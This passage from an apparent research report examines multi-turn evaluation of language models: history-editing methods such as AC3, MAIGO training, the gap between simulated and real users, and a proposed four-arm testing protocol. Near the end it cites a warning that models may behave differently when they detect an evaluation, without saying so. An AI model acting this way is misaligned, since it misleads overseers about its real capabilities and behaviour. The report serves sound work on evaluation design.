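The default version, Gated Reset, usually skips the first two user messages and allows at most three resets per conversation. The researchers tested it with GPT-5-mini on sharded problems, regenerating only the last answer. The table shows the percentage correct.

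| History the model sees | Arithmetic | Python | Database | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| Own replies deleted | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |
| Gated Reset | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |

The rise from 15.8% to 64.4% in Python comes from about 19 problems that the researchers picked because GPT-5-mini had usually failed them. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the model would tend to do better when tested again even without help. Results on complete sets of problems are better estimates of what Reset adds. With GPT-5.4 mini, it raised accuracy from 83% to 92% in Python and from 56.1% to 75.7% on database queries.

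The arithmetic gain is doubtful for another reason. In a separate experiment with three other models, 47% of the analyzer's notes on arithmetic problems already contained the answer. On the remaining problems, AC3 did not improve results. For Python and database queries, the notes almost never contained the answer, and the gains remained.

Having a model summarise the conversation without looking for errors didn't help. Database accuracy was 53.3% or lower, compared with 56.1% for the full conversation. None of the 340 summaries noted a mistake by the assistant, so its wrong assumptions remained in them. The one-sentence summaries in the study of real chats may have worked better because they were too short to include most of the detail.

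AC3 also doesn't separate harmful passages from useful ones. In one check, Reset kept only 5 of 66 passages and discarded both kinds. The audit may not be necessary for sharded problems. In one small trial, the assistant scored 63% in Python and 40% on database queries when given only the extracted request, compared with 53% and 32% when the audit was included. The benefit seems to come from stating the request cleanly and removing the old replies.

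This explains why AC3 doesn't improve on the full conversation in tau2-bench, where a clean request is not enough. Gated Reset scored 57.9%, 57.9% and 71.9% with the three models, 7 to 12 points below the full conversation, though differences of this size could be due to chance. Augment did significantly worse. Pollution may also be rare in these tasks. One of the researchers read 11 failures by GPT-5-mini and attributed only one to pollution. More often, the task was too hard or the agent ran out of steps.

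Results on real chats depend on the judge. GPT-5-mini preferred the replies produced with Gated Reset to those based on the full conversation 84% of the time. But when four models compared Reset with assistant omission on another set of replies, GPT-5-mini preferred Reset and the other three preferred omission.

### The auditor can be misled too

The first step of AC3 hides the assistant's replies from the analyzer because pollution also affects a model that only reads them. When the researchers let the analyzer see the replies while it extracted the request, accuracy with Augment fell from 80% to 40% in arithmetic, from 53% to 11% in Python and from 32% to 8% on database queries. In arithmetic and Python, that was worse than using no analyzer.

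Instructions didn't solve this problem. In another version, the analyzer saw everything, including the assistant's replies, but had to list which requirements came from the user and treat the assistant's interpretations as guesses. Accuracy in arithmetic was 40%, compared with 80% when the replies were hidden. Each figure comes from one run on a small set of problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it appeared in all three tasks.

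A reviewer that reads the reasoning it is supposed to check may repeat mistakes in that reasoning. This could affect any system in which several roles share one conversation, including the MAI-DxO panel, whose Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. A tester could measure the effect there by giving Dr. Challenger only the patient's findings and comparing its objections with those it raises after reading the shared conversation.

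### Training models to recover

Editing the history works around the weakness without changing the model, while MAIGO, the training method of Zheng and colleagues, is meant to remove it. The model first works through a sharded problem and produces its own replies, mistakes included. A slowly updated copy of the model then scores those replies using a cleaner history. For replies in the middle of the conversation, the copy is given the user's messages so far but none of the model's earlier replies. For the last reply, it is also given the complete original problem. Training shifts the model's word choices towards those to which the copy assigns high probability. Some training steps use complete prompts so that the model doesn't get worse at those.

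The method needs no answer key, because it uses the model's own behaviour under better conditions as the standard. In a related method, Chen and colleagues reward the last answer for being correct and for being one the model would probably have given to the complete prompt.

Zheng and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Qwen2.5-7B, each lasting 100 steps. The figures are average percentages over four tasks.

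| Training | Sharded | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 79.3 |
| Imitating example answers | 53.0 | 77.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 55.2 | 79.0 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 57.6 | 79.4 |
| MAIGO | 66.1 | 78.6 |

MAIGO cut the full-sequential gap from 26.5 points to 12.5, while full-information accuracy on each task stayed within 2.3 points of the original. MAIGO also raised the sharded score of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by about as much. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 61.6% without the training on middle replies, so about two thirds of the gain came from learning to give a good last answer despite a messy history, and the rest from writing better replies along the way. This supports the pollution account and shows that models can learn to resist the effect. But both models are small and old, and their failures may differ from those of frontier models.

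Even if training reduces the weakness, training may not have caused it. Liu and colleagues argue that developers reward models for being helpful and penalise evasive replies, which makes guessing a sensible strategy when facts are missing. This is plausible, but they don't test it. The comparison by Zheng and colleagues is some evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that models merely lack practice with conversations. Imitating example answers gave the model such practice but raised its sharded score by only 0.2 points, although 100 training steps may be too few to undo a habit from much longer training.

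A direct test would train two copies of the same untrained or lightly trained model, one on complete problems and the other on the same problems in pieces, with equal amounts of training and the same rewards. If only the first copy then answered early and kept its first guesses, training on complete tasks would be the likely cause. Varying the penalty for asking a question would show whether the pressure to be helpful also matters.

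## Whether simulated users stand in for real people

In most of the conversations in these experiments, a language model rather than a person played the patient, client or customer. That model's mistakes and habits affected the tested model's score.

Some of these habits lower the score. Suppose the simulated user in the snowball problem rewords "two melt every 15 minutes" as "two melt every hour". The right answer becomes three hours and 20 minutes, but the scoring still expects five hours. A simulated user that never objects to a wrong assumption can also lower the score if a real person would have corrected the assumption. Other habits raise the score. The model doesn't have to ask about the melting if the simulated user mentions it in the first message, and it doesn't have to interpret vague replies if the user answers every question clearly.

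### Two checks of the simulated user

To check their simulation, Laban and colleagues read 200 sharded conversations (the caption of their results table says 100). They report errors in fewer than 5% of conversations, and errors that harmed the tested model in fewer than 2%. The 5% figure looks more like a rate per message. The simulated user revealed exactly one complete shard about 96% of the time, so if errors are independent, about 15% of conversations with four such messages would contain at least one error. Most errors did no harm, partly because the simulated user sometimes corrected itself later. Laban and colleagues judged 97.8% of the conversations valid, including all those on database queries and software commands and 96% of those on arithmetic and Python.

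AC3's developers built a filter to remove problems in which the simulated user's rewording had changed or dropped a requirement. For each problem the model failed, they asked GPT-5 whether the simulated user's messages contained enough information to solve the original question. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that the filter removed 3 of 23 arithmetic problems, 6 of 25 Python problems and none of the 25 database problems, or 12% overall.

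The two checks can both be right because they used different samples. Laban and colleagues apparently read a general sample of conversations, while the AC3 researchers examined only problems that GPT-5-mini had failed in at least 60% of earlier runs. A distorted message makes failure likely, so distortions should be more common among those problems. If the nine removed problems were the only affected ones in the full sets of 310, the rate would be 3%, close to what Laban and colleagues found. The true rate is probably higher, since the filter skipped the easier problems and flagged only clear cases.

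Errors in a few percent of conversations can't explain a 39% drop in the average score. But in a study that keeps only the hardest problems, one in eight may be impossible to solve from what the simulated user wrote.

A filter can introduce its own bias. The AC3 study ran its filter once, on ordinary conversations, and excluded the same problems for every method. Running it separately on each method's conversations would have favoured AC3. Because AC3 replaces about five user messages with one, GPT-5 would have judged the user's side incomplete more often and excluded more of AC3's failures. A tester measuring the gap between full and sequential scores should also filter the successful conversations, because removing only failures raises the sequential score.

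*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) uses another safeguard during the conversation. The simulated user must name the shard that each message reveals. If it names an invalid shard or writes an empty reply, the software sends the stored text of a shard instead. This prevents turns that reveal nothing, but a message with a wrong number could still pass. Always sending the stored text would rule out such errors but make the conversation less natural.

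### How much of the drop comes from rewording

Wording also changes before the conversation starts, when a designer splits a question into shards. Handa and Azad, who tested models on questions that require several linked facts, measured how much this matters by dividing the drop into two parts:

FULL − SHARDED = (FULL − CONCAT) + (CONCAT − SHARDED)

The first part is the loss from rewording the question as shards, and the second is the loss from spreading those shards over several turns. Any further rewording by the simulated user counts toward the second part. The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. The table shows the average points lost across ten models, and a negative number is a gain.

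| Search method | Rewording | Conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (answers from memory) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| BM25 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| RAPTOR | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 |
| Dense | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| ToG-2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| LightRAG | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| HippoRAG | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Across the seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points, and the conversation recovered 0.6 of those points. Rewording hurt BM25 most because it looks for documents that share words with the query. Its top five results contained 45.6% of the needed passages with the original question, but only 18.6% with the list of shards. In conversation it searched again at every turn, and together these searches found 35.3%. Rewording lowered the scores of HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2 only slightly, probably because they first use a language model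 to pick out the names or keywords in the query.

The conversation itself does harm, but it also gives the model extra searches and extra attempts at an answer, which offset some of that harm. When Handa and Azad compared only pairs of runs in which both versions had found every needed passage, the score was still 11.6 points lower in conversation.

Rewording accounted for only about an eighth of the drop in the original sharding experiment, but for more than half here, even when the models answered from memory. The share evidently depends on the task, so without a CONCAT condition, testers may attribute a loss to the conversation when the wording caused it.

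### Medical advice for real people

A simulated user can convey the facts accurately without behaving like a person. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied whether simulated users behave like people, in a randomised experiment at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read everyday medical scenarios and imagined that the symptoms were their own. They then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

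Three groups consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and health websites. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the participant.

| | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right course of action (%) |
|---|---|---|
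| Models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| People with the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used chatbots, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Correct diagnoses got lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with people, far less often than when they read the whole scenario, partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added symptoms later in just seven of those 16. Second, people often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when a model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation,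 only a third of them correct, and people were poor at picking the right ones. A sequential test that scores the model's own diagnosis would miss this second loss.

Simulated users were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated users scored 10 points higher on choosing the course of action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on ten scenarios. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none, and such extreme scores weaken the measured relationship even if people and simulated users find the same scenarios hard.

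Real people varied much more than simulated users. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held back a detail to test the chatbot's suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected these conversations in 2024. Newer models may be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out, so the loss may have changed.

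### Customers who say little

Tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, tests agents that serve customers of an airline or an online shop. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in the benchmark's 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. With most of the general-purpose models as customers, the agent looked better than it did with people.

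One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if available, the order number, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the customer, responded to all three requests in full sentences, saying it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People and simulated customers also reacted differently to mistakes. When the agent opened the wrong booking, one person repeated that it was the wrong reservation, whereas GPT-4o apologised and gave the agent something else to do.

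The human conversations may be tidier than real ones. Zhou and colleagues kept only those in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role well, which may have removed some of the confusion that real customers cause.

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shop tasks by how often GPT-4o had solved them in five runs with another copy of GPT-4o as the customer. On tasks it had never solved in those runs, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks it had solved in three of the five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Part of this is luck, since a task that failed five times would tend to go better in new runs with any customer. A simulator can be far off on particular tasks and still come close on average. The average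 success rate here was 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with people.

The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones, and blamed the customer alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. Results also depended on which model simulated the customer. With the same agent on all 115 shop tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Someone comparing two agents tested with different simulators could mistake a difference of this size for progress.

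A simulator may also represent some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across the difficulty levels, the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Seshadri and colleagues found no significant differences between young participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

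### Making simulated users more realistic

In a test by Zhou and colleagues, telling a simulator to behave more like a person made it less similar to people overall. On 50 tasks, they prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back after errors. Its score on a 100-point index of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%.

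Models trained to play users may imitate them better than models that are only prompted. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents UserLM-2.0, a trained model. In the real conversations used for comparison, people revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, and a third of their messages only repeated earlier information. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which were only prompted, revealed much more at the start. UserLM-2.0 came closest to the human pattern, though a large gap remained.

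Sharded tests may have the opposite fault and be too hard in some respects. They open with the bare request and release the facts more slowly than these people did. They also leave out the repetition, which helped models when Laban and colleagues added it to their conversations.

In other respects, simulated users are easier for models than real people are. The simulated user eventually supplies every fact, whereas in an earlier experiment that Laban and colleagues cite, people who had to convey a complete problem through a chat window included all of it only 34% of the time. Chen and colleagues point out in *Found in Conversation* that shards also never contradict each other, while real users sometimes get details wrong. Laban and colleagues expect models to do even worse with real users than in their simulation. That is plausible, but because the simulation is harder than real use in some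 ways and easier in others, it remains a guess until someone runs the same problems with people.

### What a simulated user can support

Simulated users are good for controlled experiments because a tester can run thousands of conversations, change one thing at a time and measure the effect on the score. If the tester has checked that the messages contain the necessary facts, a wrong final answer is a failure of the model, even if few people would write such messages. The checks on SDBench's gatekeeper and LexPilot's client support this use because they tested whether the simulators handled the facts properly, not whether they talked like real patients and clients.

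Both tau-bench studies used a single agent in their human conversations, so they can't show whether several agents would rank in the same order with simulated customers as with real ones. The order could well differ, because a simulator that provides all its information unprompted hides the advantage of an agent that asks good questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

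Testers need real people to predict how often a model will succeed in use. Tests with simulated users overstated success by at least 26 points when the task was to name a medical condition and by up to 14 points in customer service, but understated it on the hardest retail tasks. Because the error varies in both size and direction, no fixed correction could make these scores predict success with real people.

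## A common protocol for testing frontier models

Two laboratories can test the same model on the same cases and report different scores because one used a more talkative simulated user, a stricter limit on questions or a harness that deleted old messages. A common protocol would standardize some of these choices and have testers publish the rest.

### What existing guidance covers

Government institutes have started to agree on general rules for testing. In July 2026, institutes from nine countries and the European Union issued joint guidance, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It advises testers to run each item several times, keep complete logs, check automated judges against human ones, and record the model version, provider and settings. It defines multi-turn evaluations in its glossary but gives no procedure for them, and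 it leaves tests of agents to other documents. The network's members were still raising open questions about agents when they met in Seoul that month, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

The network built on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, and that the public could comment on it until March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft omits asking models how confident they are. It also argues that testers should treat repeated runs as a requirement, because one model may always fail the same tasks, which a developer can then work on, while another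 with equal accuracy fails different tasks each time.

Medicine has reporting checklists, such as TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, for studies of language models. They cover what a study should disclose, and researchers decide how to design the test.

Shared software already handles much of the routine work. Inspect and Moonshot, which the network recommends, send prompts to models, handle errors and log the results. NVIDIA's *Agent Evaluation* describes software that hides the answer key from the agent and stores each attempt's final output and a trace of its steps. A tester could record a sequential test with such tools, but would still have to decide which facts to release and when.

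None of these documents appears to set a standard for sequential release, or to require a full-information score for comparison.

Laboratories' own reports mostly use "multi-turn" for something other than evidence that arrives in steps. The multi-turn section of Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests, and the July card for Claude Opus 5 added a multi-turn suite on election integrity. The September card also lists HealthBench, ARC-AGI and many agentic tasks, some of which involve missing information or evidence from tools. But none of its headings refers to a test that compares results on the same cases when the facts are given all at once and when they are given in steps.

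The September card contains two relevant precedents. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor on factual questions, and so gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. A sequential test needs figures for both right and wrong answers in cases with missing evidence. Anthropic also classed a test of influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because it used simulated targets instead of people.

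### Four versions of every case

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark design, recommends measuring the intended phenomenon and nothing else. A single sequential score can't do this, because it mixes the effects of the choice of questions, the stopping point, the weighing of evidence and the wording of the shards. Separating these effects requires several versions, or arms, of each case. The specification below combines precautions that the experiments took or turned out to need, and no institute has endorsed it.

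| Arm | What the model receives | What the arm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The original case in one prompt | The full-information score |
| Joined | All the shards in one prompt | The effect of rewording the case |
| Fixed release | The same shards in the same order, one per turn | The effect of receiving facts in steps |
| On request | The opening shard, then whatever the model asks for | The effect of choosing questions and when to stop |

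The first three arms correspond to FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED, except that the software sends the stored text of each shard without rewording it. The joined and fixed-release arms therefore contain the same facts in the same words.

The arms must also use the same scoring and instructions. Final accuracy counts only the model's answer at the end, so extra attempts during a conversation earn no credit. The instructions in every arm give the same permission to wait or abstain, and the last message states that no more information is available.

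In the on-request arm, replies should come from stored facts wherever possible, as in Cloud-OpsBench's replayable snapshots. The tester should count requests for facts that the file lacks. If the gatekeeper invents results for those requests, the tester should also report how often the decisive finding was invented.

A short extra run makes the on-request arm much more informative. The tester gives a fresh copy of the same model, in one prompt, all the facts that the original obtained. If the fresh copy solves the case and the original didn't, the original had gathered enough evidence but misused it.

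### What to record and what to publish

After each fact, the tester asks the model for its current answer, the alternatives, the probability of each, and whether it would now answer, ask, wait or abstain. The alternatives show whether a correct answer that came late had been listed from the start. To keep these questions out of the main conversation, the software can ask them in a copy and then discard it.

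Several details need publishing because they have changed results substantially in past experiments.

| Detail | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Wording and order of the shards | Rewording caused more than half of the loss in Handa and Azad's questions |
| Evidence source, with its error rate | One agent solved 67.0% or 75.9% of shop tasks, depending on the model that played the customer |
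| Harness, including the history it keeps | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Limits on turns, tool calls and reasoning | GPT 5.1 scored zero on changing coding requests when it had 100 tool calls per message |
| Stopping rule, and what the model knows of it | Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained in 21.7% of MINT cases with the question first and 2.0% with it last |

The list should also include the company that serves the model. The International Network warns that providers may run the same model with different context lengths or with its numbers stored less precisely, which can change its abilities.

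Whether every model should use the same harness depends on the purpose of the test. The network advises grading all outputs by the same criteria, but standardising prompts and settings only as far as that purpose requires. For sequential tests, this supports reporting two scores, as ARC Prize does: one with a common harness and one with the developer's own. The cases, evidence and scoring should be identical in both.

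### The earlier conversation is part of the test

Testers sometimes use the last message of a real conversation as a prompt by itself, but removing the earlier messages can make it impossible to answer. For example, someone might ask for a travel laptop, add a budget, say it must run Linux, reject one suggestion and then write, "Which is better?"

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, August 2026) measured how much the earlier turns of a conversation affect a model's answer to the last message. GPT-5.4 mini answered the last message of 180 conversations, drawn from a commercial collection and a public one, in three conditions: with the whole conversation, with the last message alone, and with the last message plus a summary of the earlier turns in at most 160 words. The model that wrote the summary wasn't given the last message, so it couldn't tailor the summary to it. GPT-5.5 then judged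 whether the answers differed in a way that could change what the user did, such as a different recommendation. Differences in tone or detail didn't count.

| History the model saw | Answers materially different from those with the whole conversation | Satisfaction with the answer (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | – | 3.80 |
| Summary | 30.8% | 3.78 |
| None | 44.7% | 3.31 |

The summary preserved the average quality of the answers but often changed their content. Some of that change is probably due to chance, but Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, so there is no record of how often two answers to the same conversation would differ. The 13.9-point difference between the summary and no-history conditions is better evidence, since chance affects both.

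Removing the history changed 68.5% of answers in the commercial collection but 35.4% in the public one. The study excluded high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests, so neither figure applies to the cases where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

Each test item has to include the earlier messages, labelled by author, and the rule for shortening them. If a product summarises old messages, a test that keeps them in full measures a different system. This applies to ordinary chats as much as to ARC-AGI-3.

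### Repeated runs and cases without an answer

Each case should run several times in every arm. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task, and a small calculation shows what that gains. Suppose a test has 200 cases, and a model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 60%, with this standard error:

Standard error = √[(V_cases + V_runs / m) / n]

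Here n is the number of cases, m is the number of runs per case, V_cases is the variance of the success rates between cases (0.09), and V_runs is the average variance between runs of the same case (0.15). With one run per case, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. Five runs per case reduce it to 2.4, but even unlimited runs would leave it at 2.1, because the 200 cases are a sample of all the cases the tester could have used.

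That limit disappears if the tester wants to know only how the model does on these 200 cases. The V_cases term then drops out, and five runs reduce the standard error from 2.7 points to 1.2. NIST's statistical guidance of February 2026 distinguishes between these two aims. A tester comparing two arms also benefits more from repetition than the first calculation implies, because both arms use the same cases and much of the variation between cases cancels out.

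The test also needs cases that the available evidence can't resolve. A tester can make one by taking a solvable case and withholding the decisive fact in all four arms, then having experts confirm that the remaining evidence is insufficient. The model should end by abstaining or naming what is missing. The solvable cases should be about as hard as the unsolvable ones, because a cautious prompt prevents few correct answers when the solvable cases are easy.

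Some cases should also have versions that start the same way but have different answers. For example, a scan might be normal in one version and abnormal in another. As in MT-InfoSeek, a model then gains little by always guessing the most common explanation.

### Defining the scores

The central measure is the full-sequential gap between the complete and fixed-release arms. Within the fixed-release arm, first-answer accuracy is the share of all cases in which the model's first answer is right, and final accuracy is the share in which its last answer is right. Cases without an answer stay in the denominator, and the tester reports their number separately. A helpful revision changes a wrong first answer into a right final one, and a harmful revision does the reverse. The four figures must satisfy an equation, so a reader can check them:

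Final accuracy = first-answer accuracy + helpful revisions − harmful revisions

GPT-5-mini's published results on MINT pass this check, since 76.5 + 20.0 − 1.7 = 94.8. The equation holds only if every case with a final answer counts in all four figures, including cases the model answered only once.

The early-stopping rate is the share of solvable cases in which the model first answers before the experts' stopping point. The late-stopping rate is the share in which it first answers after that point or never answers. Some early answers are harmless, so the early-stopping rate needs to appear next to the revisions.

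The stated probabilities receive a score at every step:

Step score = ½ × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The sum runs over the possible explanations. For each one, pᵢ is the probability the model gave it, and oᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An explanation the model left out gets a probability of 0. This is a form of the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means the model was certain of a wrong answer. A model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimates, so overstating its confidence doesn't help.

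Averaging the step scores over a case rewards a model that moves towards the right explanation early without claiming certainty too soon. Models should be compared on this average only in the fixed-release arm, where they all have the same evidence. Even an ideal reasoner won't score zero, because the first facts are seldom enough to identify the right explanation.

Errors in the answer key can badly distort this measure. Researchers at Princeton University found that tau-bench graded some correct solutions as wrong, which made agents that were confident in those solutions look overconfident. Nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own success on a subset of tasks without known errors.

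The on-request arm also needs a score for final sufficiency, which Huang and colleagues used to check whether a model had gathered enough evidence. A model can score well on accuracy despite investigating poorly, as Wang and colleagues found with GPT-5 in Cloud-OpsBench.

The protocol measures the price of the tests, the number of questions and the computing used separately from accuracy. It counts questions as well as computing because a question that costs a few cents to process may take an hour of a patient's time.

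### Two models that tie

An invented example shows what final accuracy leaves out. The test has ten cases, each with two possible diagnoses and four facts that arrive one at a time. Experts agree that three facts are enough to choose a diagnosis.

Model P answers after the first fact every time and is right in five cases. After the third fact, it changes its answer in five cases, correcting four mistakes and abandoning one right answer. It always gives its current answer a probability of 90%.

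Model Q answers after the third fact in eight cases and after the fourth in two. Seven of its ten first answers are right, including both that it gives after the fourth fact. It corrects one of its three mistakes after the fourth fact. It assigns each diagnosis a probability of 50% until it answers, and then assigns 80% to its current answer.

| Score | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
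| First answers right | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Answered before the stopping point | 10 | 0 |
| Answered after the stopping point | 0 | 2 |
| Helpful revisions | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful revisions | 1 | 0 |
| Average probability score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Facts seen before the first answer, per case | 1.0 | 3.2 |

With two diagnoses, the step score is the squared probability on the wrong one. Model P scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. It is right at every step in four cases, which average 0.01. It is right at two steps and wrong at two in five cases, which average 0.41, and wrong at every step in one case, which averages 0.81. The overall average is (4 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.41 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.29. Model P therefore does worse than a model that gives both diagnoses 50% at every step, which would score 0.25, even though Model P's final answer is right in eight of the ten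 cases.

Which model is better depends on how people will use it. Someone who reads only the last reply gets equally good answers from both. If a hospital acts on the first answer, Model Q is right in two more cases than Model P. If each fact is a test that costs $100, the hospital spends $100 per case before Model P answers and $320 before Model Q does. Over the ten cases, the two extra right answers cost $2,200, or $1,100 each. The extra tests are worth paying for only if a wrong answer does more than $1,100 of harm.

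### Where the gap comes from

The two models also took the same cases in the other arms. The table shows the number of right answers.

| | Complete | Joined | Fixed release | Rewording loss | Sequential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Q | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

As in Handa and Azad's analysis, the full-sequential gap is the sum of the loss from rewording and the loss from receiving the facts in steps. Model P's gap is 20 percentage points, 10 from each. Model Q's gap is 10 points, all from rewording. Better-written shards might remove Model Q's gap, but Model P would still score lower in conversation. Ten cases would be far too few to support this conclusion about real models, since each case changes the score by ten points.

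Rewording and conversation can also change the score in opposite directions. In the speech benchmark *SCB*, rewording raised GPT-4o Realtime's score by more than conversation lowered it. The resulting negative gap could be misread as evidence that conversation helped.

The on-request arm allows a similar division, using the extra run in which a fresh copy receives the collected facts:

Joined − on request = (joined − collected facts) + (collected facts − on request)

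Suppose Model P solves nine cases in the joined arm but five when it has to ask, and a fresh copy solves six from the facts P obtained. P has lost four cases, three because of evidence it never obtained and one because of the conversation. Failing to obtain evidence isn't always a fault, since some facts cost more than they are worth, so the tester has to consider those three losses alongside the cost.

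### Expense

With 200 cases, four arms and five runs, each model needs 4,000 conversations, plus the extra questions at every step. For short text problems, the 4,000 conversations would cost about $100 at the 2.5 cents each that Laban and colleagues paid. Testing a frontier model that reasons at length and makes dozens of tool calls would cost far more, and so would hiring experts to set the stopping points.

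The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and advises a small trial before any full run. If money is short, cutting the joined arm would save little, since it needs only one prompt per run, and would remove the only check on the wording. Asking for probabilities in only a random fifth of the runs would save more.

### Training to the simulator

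Publishing the simulated user lets other researchers repeat a test, but developers can then train models against it. A model could learn that the simulated patient in a medical test always reveals what medication it takes when asked an open question, and the model's score would rise without any benefit to real patients.

Testers can publish the simulator's design and some sample cases while keeping the scored cases private, as ARC Prize does with its official games. They can also run part of the test with a second, unpublished simulator based on another company's model. If a model loses its lead with the second simulator, the model had probably adapted to the first. Even with both precautions, testers still need a smaller set of conversations with real people.

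Developers who adjust a harness should do so on items that don't count toward the reported score. The network suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for scoring. It also notes that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so a large test can reserve a greater share for scoring.

### Disputed stopping points

Experts don't always agree on when the evidence is sufficient, so the protocol can use a range instead of a single official point. If one expert chooses the second fact and two choose the third, an answer after the first fact is early, an answer after the second or third is on time, and an answer after the fourth is late. With a wider range, fewer answers count as early or late, which is appropriate when the experts are unsure.

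To avoid hindsight bias, the experts should read the case one fact at a time, without knowing how it ends. They also need to know which decision they are judging, such as admitting a patient or naming the disease. For invented cases with known probabilities, the tester can calculate the optimal stopping point instead of relying on experts.

### Questions that change the behaviour

Asking a model for alternatives after every fact may make it reason better than it would in ordinary use. That probably explains the negative gaps in *ER-Reason*. A tester who used such prompts only in the fixed-release arm could shrink or even reverse the gap.

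Asking the extra questions in a copy of the conversation that is then discarded avoids most of this problem. But some providers don't let testers copy a model's hidden reasoning, so the copy may have less information than the original. Testers should therefore run some conversations without the extra questions and some with them in the main conversation, and report any difference in final accuracy.

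Repeated requests for probabilities may also signal to the model that it is being tested. The International Network warns that models may behave differently when they detect an evaluation, and can do so without mentioning it. Making the requests only in discarded copies keeps that signal out of the conversation that determines the score.

### Comparing medicine with software

A shard in a medical case may be one sentence, while a single tool reply in an outage may run to thousands of lines. The domains also differ in how many answers are possible and how much a model can guess from the opening. A ten-point gap in medicine therefore doesn't mean the same as a ten-point gap in incident response, and their average would have no clear meaning.

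One way to make them more comparable is to ask how much of the available benefit a model got from the evidence:

Share of benefit = (fixed release − opening only) / (complete − opening only)

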